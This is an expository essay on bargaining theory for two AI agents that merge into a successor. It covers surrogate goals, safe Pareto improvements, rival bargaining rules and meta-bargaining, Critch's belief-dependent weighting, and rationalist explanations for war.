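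In a merger, a surrogate goal would not improve B's terms. A could threaten the surrogate and still get 62% of the resource under the Nash rule. But if the talks failed and A carried out its threat, B's original goals would stay at their fallback of 0.3 instead of dropping to 0. B would also have to keep the surrogate goal out of the successor, which would otherwise spend resources on something B never wanted.

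### Improvements that leave bargaining power alone

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party ends up at least as well off, however the agents would otherwise have bargained. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets the parties pay each other.

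One of their examples is a version of chicken. Two drivers each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they agree beforehand on what they will do for each combination:

| What the drivers write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
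| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The agreement can improve the payoffs because the second driver has another option, conceding, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never concede without compensation. Under the agreement, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to the second, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve.

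Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers have the same reasons as before to write "dare" or "swerve". A driver who expected to win the original game should expect to win this one too, so both can accept the agreement even if each expects to win. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash because removing that risk would give the drivers less reason to swerve and so change the game.

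Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated two-player games, payments made such improvements larger and much more common. But a game often allows several improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Payments also tended to make this choice harder, because they make it easier to shift gains from one player to the other. The drivers therefore have a new bargaining problem, and if they cannot agree on an improvement, they are left with the original game.

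DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem for computer programs that can read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants might have to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's user and 1 to the other user, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite, no meeting takes place and both users get 0. Each assistant could instead run a program that checks whether their demands would clash. If they would, and both programs name the same better outcome, such as the third slot, the programs switch to it.

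DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what players expect of each other, each player is always willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 for each user here. They also show that renegotiation cannot always guarantee more. In the running example, it guarantees an agent nothing, because an efficient division can give that agent none of the resource.

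The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, is working on how to get AI systems to adopt such improvements. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. But the parties may make incompatible commitments before adopting them. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both can lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done.

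### The cost of threats that someone carries out

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why this danger could matter more than the terms of any deal in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. They ask whether groups with different moral views could reach an excellent future by trading with each other. They are optimistic about trade in general, but threats are their main worry. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he is likely to think the world worse than it would have been without Alice.

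Even rare threats could do great damage if harm takes fewer resources to produce than good, or if it counts for more. If a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats did 100 times as much harm as it could otherwise do good, then spending 1% of all resources this way would do slightly more harm than the other 99% could do good. According to Forethought's essay, people with the best values may also be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

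Surrogate goals would help with the first of these problems but not the second, since they leave extortion as profitable as before. A rule that ignores threats would help with both if everyone accepted it, but the parties best at making threats have the least reason to accept it. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and they doubt that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

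## Choosing the rule that divides the gain

Even if A and B agree on the resource, their utility functions and the fallback, they can still disagree on the division, because different bargaining rules produce different shares from the same facts. Each agent will prefer the rule that gives it more.

### Four rules and four divisions

Let A's fallback utility be 0.5 and B's be 0, perhaps because A can hold a quarter of the resource alone and B can hold none. A will refuse any share below 25%, while B will accept any share. In A's best deal, A takes the whole resource, for a utility of 1. In B's best deal, A gets a quarter and B gets the rest, for a utility of 0.87.

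The Nash rule maximises the product of the two agents' gains over the fallback. The equal-gain rule picks the point on the Pareto frontier where both agents gain the same amount, here 0.41 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each agent the same fraction of the gain it would get from its own best deal. Here that fraction is 65%, so A gains 0.33 out of a possible 0.5 and B gains 0.56 out of 0.87. The equal-sacrifice rule makes both agents fall short of their best deals by the same amount, here 0.23.

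| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Nash | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Equal gain | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

If both fallbacks were 0, all four rules would divide the resource evenly. A's better fallback adds 9 percentage points to its share under equal sacrifice, 18 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, 21 under Nash and 33 under equal gain. A will therefore argue for equal gain and B for equal sacrifice, and each can defend its choice as a form of equality.

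B could add that equal sacrifice leads to the least arming, as Anbarci and colleagues proved for identical agents. But A already has its strong fallback, so this argument gives A no reason to accept the rule.

### The condition behind each rule

Theorists usually defend a bargaining rule by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and proving that it is the only rule that meets them all. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys these results. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules share three conditions and differ in a fourth. Both always pick a Pareto-optimal outcome, treat parties in identical positions identically, and produce an outcome that does not depend on the units of anyone's utility.

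The fourth condition for the Nash rule is that if the parties agree on an outcome and then learn that some other options were never available, they should keep their agreement. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, gives an example where this matters. Two people split a dollar. The first values every cent equally. The second values the first 50 cents just as much, but hardly cares about anything beyond that. The Nash rule gives each of them 50 cents, however little the second person values the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the first person almost 67 cents, because the second person's best deal is worth only about half as much as the first person's.

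Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to Nash's condition and replaced it with the requirement that if new options leave one party's best deal unchanged, the other party should not end up worse off. The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose the fallbacks are 0 and the successor can give A and B utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75). The Nash rule picks (0.75, 0.75). If the successor also learns how to produce (1, 0.7), the Nash rule switches to that, and B drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead picks a lottery that gives each of them about 0.77. Under the Nash rule, B might therefore hide that it knows how to produce the new option.

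The equal-gain rule goes further, because no party loses under it when the options grow. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lacks this property. If the second person in Serrano's example starts to value the whole dollar, the first person's share falls from almost 67 cents to 50, even though the two have more utility to divide.

Equal gain does this by comparing A's utility directly with B's, so its outcome depends on the units. If B halves all its utilities, which changes none of its choices, A's share falls from 83% to 64%. Equal sacrifice also depends on the units, but there B benefits from doubling its utilities, which cuts A's share from 59% to 49%.

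*Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) derives equal sacrifice from a list of conditions that includes concavity. Concavity means, roughly, that nobody should lose by agreeing before a coin toss instead of after it. Suppose the fallbacks are 0 and a coin will decide which of two tasks the successor faces. In one task, A and B divide something worth 2 to A or 1 to B. In the other, both can get 1.

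If A and B apply the Nash rule after the coin lands, B gets 0.5 in one case and 1 in the other, an average of 0.75. If they apply it beforehand to their average utilities, B gets only 0.63, while A's average rises from 1 to 1.25, so B would rather wait. Under equal sacrifice, B expects 0.67 either way. This consistency is an advantage for a merger, which settles in advance how the successor will handle cases that haven't come up yet.

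Equal gain also passes the coin test, but it can waste possible gains. If the successor could give A at most 0.6 and B at most 0.9, and could do both at once, equal gain from a fallback of 0 would give B only 0.6, while equal sacrifice would give both agents their maximum. Herrero Blanco and Marco Gil (1992), in *A note on the equal-loss principle for bargaining problems*, point out that equal sacrifice does not always keep every party above its fallback. This problem does not arise when there are only two parties and each one's best deal leaves the other its fallback.

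None of these conditions is so compelling that an agent must give up 10 or 20 percentage points of the resource for it. Still, the four rules leave A and B with less to argue about, because they narrow the range of A's possible share from 25–100% to 59–83%.

That narrowing depends on treating the agents alike. Kıbrıs describes a family of weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to a power representing its bargaining strength, then multiply the results. These rules meet all of Nash's conditions except equal treatment, and by choosing suitable powers, A could use one to defend any share from 25% upwards.

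### Bargaining over rules

If A and B cannot agree on a rule, they could bargain over which rule to use, then over how to conduct that bargaining, and so on without end. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, proposed a procedure that stops this regress. Each party names a rule, which determines its demand. If the two demands are incompatible, the parties strike out every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded. They then apply both rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat.

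Suppose A names the Nash rule and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A demands 71% of the resource and B demands 32%, a total of 103%. The parties strike out outcomes where A gets more than 71% or B gets more than 32%. A's demand stays the same, because removing options the Nash rule would not select doesn't change its result. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each party's best possible deal, and B's has shrunk by a slightly larger proportion than A's. This raises A's share under that rule from 68.2% to 69.7%. The next two rounds raise it to 70.4% and 70.7%, and it keeps approaching the Nash rule's 71.1%, so B gains nothing by naming the other rule.

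Van Damme proved that the Nash rule is the only one that both parties can name in every bargaining problem without either wishing it had named another. Neither party has to find the Nash rule fair. But the result covers only rules that are Pareto optimal, treat identical parties identically, do not depend on the units of utility, and never hurt a party whose opponent becomes more cautious about risk. Equal gain and equal sacrifice both depend on those units, so the procedure excludes A's and B's favourite rules from the start.

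Trockel's *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution* removes this restriction with a different procedure. Any number of parties can name any rule, and the procedure still leads to the Nash rule.

Other procedures lead to other rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a procedure by the economist Youngsub Chun so that equal gain becomes the only rule that parties can safely name in every problem. A gets 12 more points under that version than under van Damme's, so it has reason to insist on it.

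Van Damme's procedure can also waste part of the resource, as Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*. Suppose each agent names the rule that gives it less, so that A names Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 68%, while B names Nash and demands 29%. The demands are compatible, so the procedure stops with 3% unused. Naeve-Steinweg's modified version avoids the waste and still leads to the Nash rule.

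### How the procedure selects the rule

The same dependence appears when parties exchange offers without mentioning rules. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts, and both lose a little from delay. As they become equally and almost perfectly patient, the result approaches the Nash outcome. Serrano explains that the parties only weigh offers close to the final agreement, so distant possibilities, such as each party's best possible deal, do not affect the result.

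Hervé Moulin, another economist, designed a procedure in which the best deals do matter. Each party bids a number between 0 and 1, and the higher bidder proposes a division. If the other party refuses, it makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid; otherwise the talks fail. A higher bid makes a party more likely to propose, but if it wins, it also gives the other party a better chance of making the final offer. In the example with A and B, both would bid 0.65, and the proposer would have to offer the other party 65% of its best possible gain, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

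Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) showed that one procedure leads to the Nash outcome if the parties cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if they can revise them freely. *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (Serrano, 2020) describes a version of alternating offers that leads to the Nash outcome when disagreement does the parties little harm and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome when it does them a lot of harm.

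These models identify features of a negotiation that can settle the terms without an agreement on fairness. They are less useful for designing a negotiation between A and B, because each can work out which procedure will favour it. Someone must also enforce the procedure. Nash assumed "a sort of umpire" to enforce threats and demands. Two AIs might replace the umpire with code that both have inspected, but they would first have to agree on what the code does.

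### Smaller stakes in each round

Diffractor, who proposed the ROSE value, ran into a different form of the regress. For agents without money, the ROSE value can allow more than one outcome, and each agent will want the one that suits it best. Diffractor suggested treating this dispute as a new bargaining problem, with a better fallback than the original. Neither agent can do worse than the allowed outcome it likes least, so they might as well guarantee themselves that much and bargain only over the rest.

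The idea also works for A and B's dispute over rules. Under A's equal-gain rule, B gets 17% of the resource. Under B's equal-sacrifice rule, A gets 59%. Suppose they guarantee these amounts, which leaves 24% in dispute, and apply both rules again with the guaranteed amounts as the new fallback. Equal gain now gives A 75% and equal sacrifice gives it 69%, a gap of less than 6 points. After another round, the two rules give A 72.5% and 71.2%.

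| | A's share, equal sacrifice | A's share, equal gain | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fallback | 59.4% | 83.1% | 23.6 points |
| After one guarantee | 69.0% | 74.6% | 5.5 points |
| After two guarantees | 71.2% | 72.5% | 1.3 points |

If the talks broke down after two guarantees, A and B would lose less than 6% of the resource, and a third guarantee would reduce the loss to about 1%. Diffractor had not proved that the method works in general, and was particularly unsure about more than two parties. For two parties like A and B, though, the method is an answer to the claim that an endless regress must leave everything unsettled.

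A reader of Diffractor's proposal objected that one obstinate party could still put the whole agreement at risk to win the last small part of the gain. Whether it can depends on which guarantees are already binding. Once three are in force, B can put only the last 1.3 points at risk. But B can refuse to sign the first guarantee unless A accepts equal sacrifice, and at that stage the fallback is still 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

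The guarantees also give both parties a reason to start with extreme claims. If A had opened by claiming 95%, B's first guarantee would have been 5%, and equal gain would have given A 86% in the next round instead of 75%. To prevent this, A and B would need to limit their opening claims, so they would again have to argue over which rules are reasonable.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Diffractor conceded that an opponent can always be obstinate, but replied that an agent can behave so that the opponent gains nothing by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had proposed a way to do this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under his proposal, an agent should accept an outcome it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

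Yudkowsky's example is a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat four times. Each round gives both players 3 points if they cooperate and 2 if neither does, so they can get 12 each by always cooperating or 8 each by never cooperating. Suppose the first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. They could settle on 10 for the first player and 11 for the second. Each player then gets slightly less than the other thought it deserved, so neither gains from its own view of fairness, and both still do better than 8.

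In one commenter's summary of the principle, each player gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In the running example, A would get the 59% that B's rule allows it, and B would get the 17% that A's rule allows. The other 24% would be wasted. This is a large loss, but without a deal A would hold 25% and the other 75% would be lost.

A's claim has no effect on what A receives, so A cannot gain by exaggerating it. This works only because the remaining 24% is wasted. If A and B expected to divide it afterwards, they would be using Diffractor's guarantees, and they would again gain from making extreme claims.

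When one side makes a single offer, the other can apply the same principle by accepting with a certain probability. *Ultimatum game* describes this for a proposer who offers to split $10 with a responder who thinks $5 is fair. The responder accepts an offer of q dollars, if it is below $5, with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The responder accepts an offer of $4 with a probability of about 83%. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so it expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. This shortfall comes from the exponent of 1.01. With an exponent of exactly 1, every unfair offer would bring the proposer $5 on average, and it would have no reason to be fair.

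Refusing every unfair offer would also discourage exploitation, but two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by one cent might then get nothing. Under Yudkowsky's policy, a small disagreement creates only a small risk that they get nothing. Discouraging exploitation this way also lowers the responder's expected gain from the $4 offer to about $3.33, compared with $4 if it simply accepted.

Suppose A offers B the 17% that equal gain allows, while B believes in equal sacrifice. B should accept with a probability just under 66%, which leaves A's expected utility just under the 0.77 A would have had under B's rule. B's expected utility is 0.27, well below the 0.41 it would get if the two agreed to waste the disputed 24% instead. A 34% chance of losing the merger is a large risk for two agents that will merge only once.

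The policy deters A only if A knows about it and believes B will stick to it. A proposer who meets an unknown responder once, without any communication, cannot know the probabilities. Agents that can read each other's code are better able to learn them, but one agent might commit first. If A irrevocably offers 17% before reading B's policy, B can only choose between that offer and nothing.

*Cooperative Oracles* generalises the principle to any number of players by giving each one a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. Each player still needs a standard of fairness to define its set. If B considers equal sacrifice fair, A already gets 9 points more than half because of its strong fallback, and B's policy protects B only against demands beyond that.

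### Standards of fairness and power

The economist Ken Binmore has argued that ideas of fairness in general come to reflect power. In his account, summarised in *Natural Justice* (2005), people settle what is fair much as Rawls proposed, by imagining that they do not know which party they will be. To do this, they need a standard for comparing utilities, which sets how much benefit to one party matters as much as a given benefit to the other.

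Binmore thinks people pick up such standards from each other. A standard spreads when it gets its holders better deals, and the process settles only when nobody could do better by pretending to hold a different one. At that point, Binmore argues, the supposedly fair outcome is the same as the Nash outcome of open bargaining.

In the running example, A gains 0.34 and B gains 0.54 under the Nash rule. A society that went through Binmore's process would therefore count 0.34 units of A's utility as equal to 0.54 units of B's. On that scale, equal gains give A 71%, just as the Nash rule does. The ratio of 0.54 to 0.34 is also the ratio of the Nash weights. People who grew up with this standard might sincerely regard it as impartial, even though it came from A's better fallback.

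Binmore sees a use for fairness when circumstances change quickly, because the old standard still applies and people can use it to reach a new agreement without another contest of strength. If A and B already share a standard, this would favour using it.

Herbert Gintis, an economist who shared Binmore's evolutionary approach, thought Binmore's account left out an important part of human behaviour. People often reward cooperation and punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off and brings no later benefit, a tendency Gintis called strong reciprocity. If enough people reject unfair deals even when they lose by it, a standard that favours the strong may not spread.

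Serrano's contrast between two models of learning also casts doubt on a general tendency towards the Nash outcome. In Peyton Young's 1993 model, people occasionally try a different demand by accident, and the Nash outcome becomes the long-run norm. In a 2018 model by Hwang and colleagues, people's experiments depend on what they last received, and the equal-gain outcome becomes the norm. Both outcomes depend on the fallback, so power affects the norm in both models, but by different amounts.

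Binmore's argument also depends on a population that bargains repeatedly. Two AIs that merge once have no history of bargaining with each other. They may have absorbed human standards in training, but different AIs might not have absorbed the same ones.

### Learning agents with different norms

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that cooperation could fail even if two agents knew each other's payoffs exactly, because one might consider the Nash rule fair while the other prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky. Here the two rules differ by only 3 points of the resource, so far more would be lost if cooperation failed than either agent could gain by insisting on its preferred rule.

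*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) reports failures of this kind in early experiments with agents that learn separately and meet only afterwards. Each agent has a welfare function, a formula for ranking outcomes that benefit everybody, which serves as a bargaining rule. In simple social dilemmas the choice of formula hardly matters, because every reasonable formula ranks the same cooperative outcome highest. In bargaining problems where the parties' positions differ, the formulas rank different outcomes highest, and agents that could follow only one formula bargained badly with each other. Agents that could adapt to another formula did better.

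How much an agent loses by adapting depends on whether the other agent adapts too. If A can follow either rule and B can follow only equal sacrifice, A's best choice is to accept 59%. B then gets its favourite outcome because it is inflexible, so a developer who foresaw this would have a reason to build an inflexible agent. If both developers did so, A and B would be back at the fallback. Yudkowsky's policy reduces this incentive by making A accept B's terms only some of the time, or only with some waste.

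In their 2025 and 2026 work on safe Pareto improvements, Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to limit the damage from such clashes without getting agents to share a norm. A could still demand 83% and B 41%, but they would agree beforehand that incompatible demands lead to something better than a failed merger.

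## Setting weights when the parties expect different things

Two agents can disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want. In one of Dai's examples from 2008, two AIs with the same goal refuse to merge because they start from different beliefs. When agents' beliefs differ, a successor with fixed weights passes up bets that both would like to make.

### A bet on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

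If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second plan.

No fixed weight leads to that plan. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below one third, cuts it in half if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives her the whole cake above that. The colour doesn't change these choices, because it affects neither utility function. At exactly one third, the robot could use the colour to break a tie between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, but Alice could still expect no more than 20.

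### How the weights change

Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* derives the general rule. The successor makes a series of observations and acts after each one. Before it starts, A and B each judge its plan by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weight w, the successor always picks the action that maximises

w × P(A) × E(A) + (1 − w) × P(B) × E(B).

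Here P(A) is the probability, under A's original beliefs, of everything the successor has observed so far, given its actions. E(A) is the utility A would expect from the action after updating on those observations. P(B) and E(B) are the same quantities for B. The value of an action depends on what the successor will do later, so the rule is recursive and one has to work backwards from the last step.

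The proof has three steps. First, the successor can choose at random between plans before it starts, so any mixture of two possible pairs of expected utilities is also possible. The frontier of possible pairs therefore never curves inward, and every Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of A's expected utility under A's beliefs and B's expected utility under B's.

Second, imagine a coin that lands heads with probability w. If it lands heads, the world works as A believes and only A's utility counts, and if tails, the same goes for B. A single agent that cannot see the coin would value every plan at the weighted sum from the first step, so it would choose the same plans.

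Third, such an agent would learn about the coin from what it observes. An observation that A predicted better than B did makes heads more likely, and A's utility counts if the coin landed heads. A's weight therefore rises, even though nobody has changed their goals.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A had given a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the event does not occur, they are 0.2 and 0.8. In the running example, this has a large effect on the division:

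| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| A's weight | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A's share | 94% | 6% |
| A's utility | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| B's utility | 0.24 | 0.97 |

A expects a utility of 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.82, and so does B by its own beliefs. An even split would give each of them 0.71. If A wins a second bet of the same kind before the successor divides the resource, its weight rises to 0.94, and a third win raises it to 0.98. If A and B gave every event the same probability, the weights would never change, which is the case Harsanyi's theorem covers.

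### What remains to bargain over

Bets make a merger easier to agree on. With fallbacks of 0.3, A and B would accept any weight for A between 0.24 and 0.76 if the successor ignored the event, and any starting weight between 0.09 and 0.91 if it settled the bet.

A bet can make a merger possible when it would otherwise fail. Suppose A and B each expect a utility of 0.75 without a deal, because each is confident of winning an open contest. Each would then refuse any share below 56%, so no fixed division could satisfy both. But both would accept a bet from which they expect 0.82. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said the main reason to aim for Pareto optimality is that a plan that leaves possible gains unused may needlessly give someone less than their fallback.

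The bet also makes the choice of weights matter less to the parties, at least near the middle of the range. If A's starting weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6, B loses 0.15 if the successor ignores the event but only 0.04 if it settles the bet. With the bet, B still expects nearly the whole resource in the case it thinks likely, so it has less reason to fight over a small change in weight.

A and B must still choose the starting weights, and the wider range gives them more to argue over at the extremes. A successor that serves only A also satisfies the theorem, and Critch describes the bargaining problem as "reduced to" choosing a part of the frontier. The theorem does not include fallbacks, so Critch lists them as a separate problem, along with the incentive to exaggerate them.

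The parties can also misreport their beliefs, and the rule does not always discourage this. A reviewer of a later paper on the same rule, in NIPS's published reviews (2018), thought that it would, since a party whose stated beliefs fit the evidence badly loses weight. But in the running example, A gains by understating its confidence. If A claims to give the event a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, its share falls from 94% to 90% if the event occurs but rises from 6% to 20% if it does not. By its true beliefs, A's expected utility rises from 0.82 to 0.85, while B's falls to 0.78. A gains because it has little use for the last few points of the resource when it already has most of it.

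### After one side has lost

If the event occurs, B gets 6% of the resource, less than the 9% its fallback was worth, so it would have done better to refuse the merger. Critch and Russell say that implicit bets could make negotiations more successful "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled. An agent that has handed over everything can no longer quit, but two governments or companies that share an AI might quit.

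Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested how this looks to the losing side. They put a simulated agent on an icy grid with two goals. One party wanted it to reach Goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach Goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so a fifth of moves would go astray.

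In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards Goal 2, then turned towards Goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the Goal 1 party by 1.25, so eight of them multiply the odds by about six. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move went astray. The Goal 1 party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and stayed there, because later updates only multiply the existing weight.

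At each step, the researchers ran 100 simulations to estimate what the losing party, given its own beliefs, would expect to get from then on. In the first run, the Goal 2 party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. In the second run, the Goal 1 party saw at once that it would get nothing. Desai and colleagues note that such a party may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment confirms that the rule works as the theorem predicts, but it was small, and neither party could leave, renegotiate or lie.

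A and B could remove much of the temptation by guaranteeing each other at least 9% of the resource. The loser then does no worse than its fallback, and each agent's initial expected utility falls by only about 0.001. The guarantee lowers expected utility more if they will bet on many events. Without the guarantee, each then expects to end up with nearly everything, for a utility close to 1. The guarantee limits that to 0.95.

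Dai gave a different answer when someone raised Critch's result in the discussion of Dai's 2019 post. Dai replied that AIs that can merge will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that agents with such a procedure can merge into another agent of the same kind. Theorists already favour procedures that an agent would not want to replace when it modifies itself. Dai had earlier proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the plan that looks best by its original beliefs and keeps to it whatever it later observes. Dai suspected that this theory might be closed under merging, in which case Critch's argument would not apply to it, but had not thought about the question much.

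Critch's proof offers some support for this. The successor maximises the same weighted sum throughout, judged by the beliefs that A and B started with. The weights appear to shift only when the plan is described step by step, with updated beliefs. An updateless B would still approve of the plan after losing, because it would judge the plan as it did at the start.

This would make the loser less likely to reopen the deal, but B would still get only 6%. It would not settle the starting weights either, because updateless agents with different original beliefs can favour different plans, and they have to choose one before any evidence comes in.

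### Whether the bet is a real gain

Unlike avoiding a war, a bet saves no resources. Whether or not the event happens, A's and B's utilities add up to 1.21 with the bet and 1.41 with an even split. If the event's true probability is one half, each has an expected utility of 0.61 from the bet, less than the 0.71 from an even split. Both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about that probability.

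*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues on these grounds that making everyone better off by their own estimate is a less compelling standard when beliefs differ. Someone who swaps an apple for bananas gains because tastes differ, which doesn't require anyone to be mistaken.

Critch largely agrees. In the interview with Filan, Critch called the theorem descriptive and said it could lead to many bad outcomes. For example, a podcast guest might trust some recording software and so agree to use it, while the host knows it violates people's privacy. The guest has in effect made a bet and lost. An AI that ran Critch's rule would settle such bets at every step, and the worse predictor would keep losing influence. Critch saw a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and feared that people might sign up to a plan that excited everyone at the start and then ruined some of them.

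Economists had found the same pattern in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, analyse traders who can bet on every event. In their leading example, the traders are equally patient and have the same attitude to risk, and their shares of total wealth change by the same formula as Critch's weights. If one trader's beliefs are closer to the truth than everyone else's, that trader's share approaches 100%, even if those beliefs are wrong. When traders differ in patience, a more patient trader can outlast a better informed one.

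Both economists later joined others in arguing for limits on such bets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare standard under which borrowing limits or transaction costs can be desirable when traders' beliefs differ. For a merger, the equivalent would be a limit on how far the successor's weights can move.

### Successors that refuse to bet

A and B could also build a successor that ignores such bets. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) studies rules that average the parties' beliefs and add up their utilities, with one set of constant weights for the beliefs and another for the utilities. In the running example, equal weights give the event an average probability of 0.5. The successor splits the resource evenly whether or not the event occurs, and each agent gets a utility of 0.71. Neither regrets the merger afterwards, but at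 the start both would prefer the bet. They also have both sets of weights to argue about.

In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato counts the parties' shared preferences only if they remain stable in the long run as evidence comes in. A shared preference for a bet fails this test once the evidence shows who was right. Pivato proves that the successor must still maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but the condition barely restricts its beliefs, so A and B would have to settle those as well as the weights.

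Some such compromise is hard to avoid. Older theorems show that if a group must act on a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and its members' beliefs differ, then respecting every unanimous preference means following one member. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) builds on these theorems and shows that a similar problem remains even when the beliefs are vague. Averaging beliefs avoids the problem by overriding the shared wish to bet. Critch's successor avoids it by tying beliefs and goals together, so that evidence about the world also changes whose goals the successor serves.

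*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds the requirement that a group rank one option at least as high as another only if some member does. Under both requirements, the kind of group it studies can respect all its members only if they share a single set of probabilities.

A and B might get closer to that by sharing what they know before they merge. Critch's theorem assumes that they have already done so, and that each knows what the other believes and sees no reason to change its mind. Filan asked whether such disagreement is rational, citing a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann which implies that people who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. Critch replied that people start from different beliefs, because their genes and cultures differ, and that they often misunderstand what they disagree about.

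Two AIs that can exchange evidence quickly may have fewer disagreements left to bet on, and if they had none, fixed weights would be efficient again. But B may have no reason to share its evidence without getting something in return if it could use that evidence to win bets against A. Critch suggests that one party could give up some of its weight in return for the other's information. A and B would then have to agree on how much weight A would give up, and A would have to judge the information's value before seeing it.

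## Reaching agreement when strength is hidden and the terms are permanent

A and B may fail to reach a deal even though both would gain from one. When Anbarci and Feltovich let pairs of people exchange offers freely over £10, a fifth of the pairs failed to agree. Countries also fight wars when both could avoid the losses by settling on the likely result beforehand. Political scientists have two main explanations for this, and a merger deals with one of them much better than the other.

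### Why countries miss deals that both would prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagines two countries, North and South, dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives North more than $30 and less than $70. The width of that range, $40, is the sum of the two countries' costs of war, so a more destructive war should be easier to avoid.

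Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon doubts that indivisibility explains many wars, because countries can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible issues are commitment problems, in which the parties cannot bind themselves to keep their promises. The two princes could draw lots if each trusted the other to accept losing.

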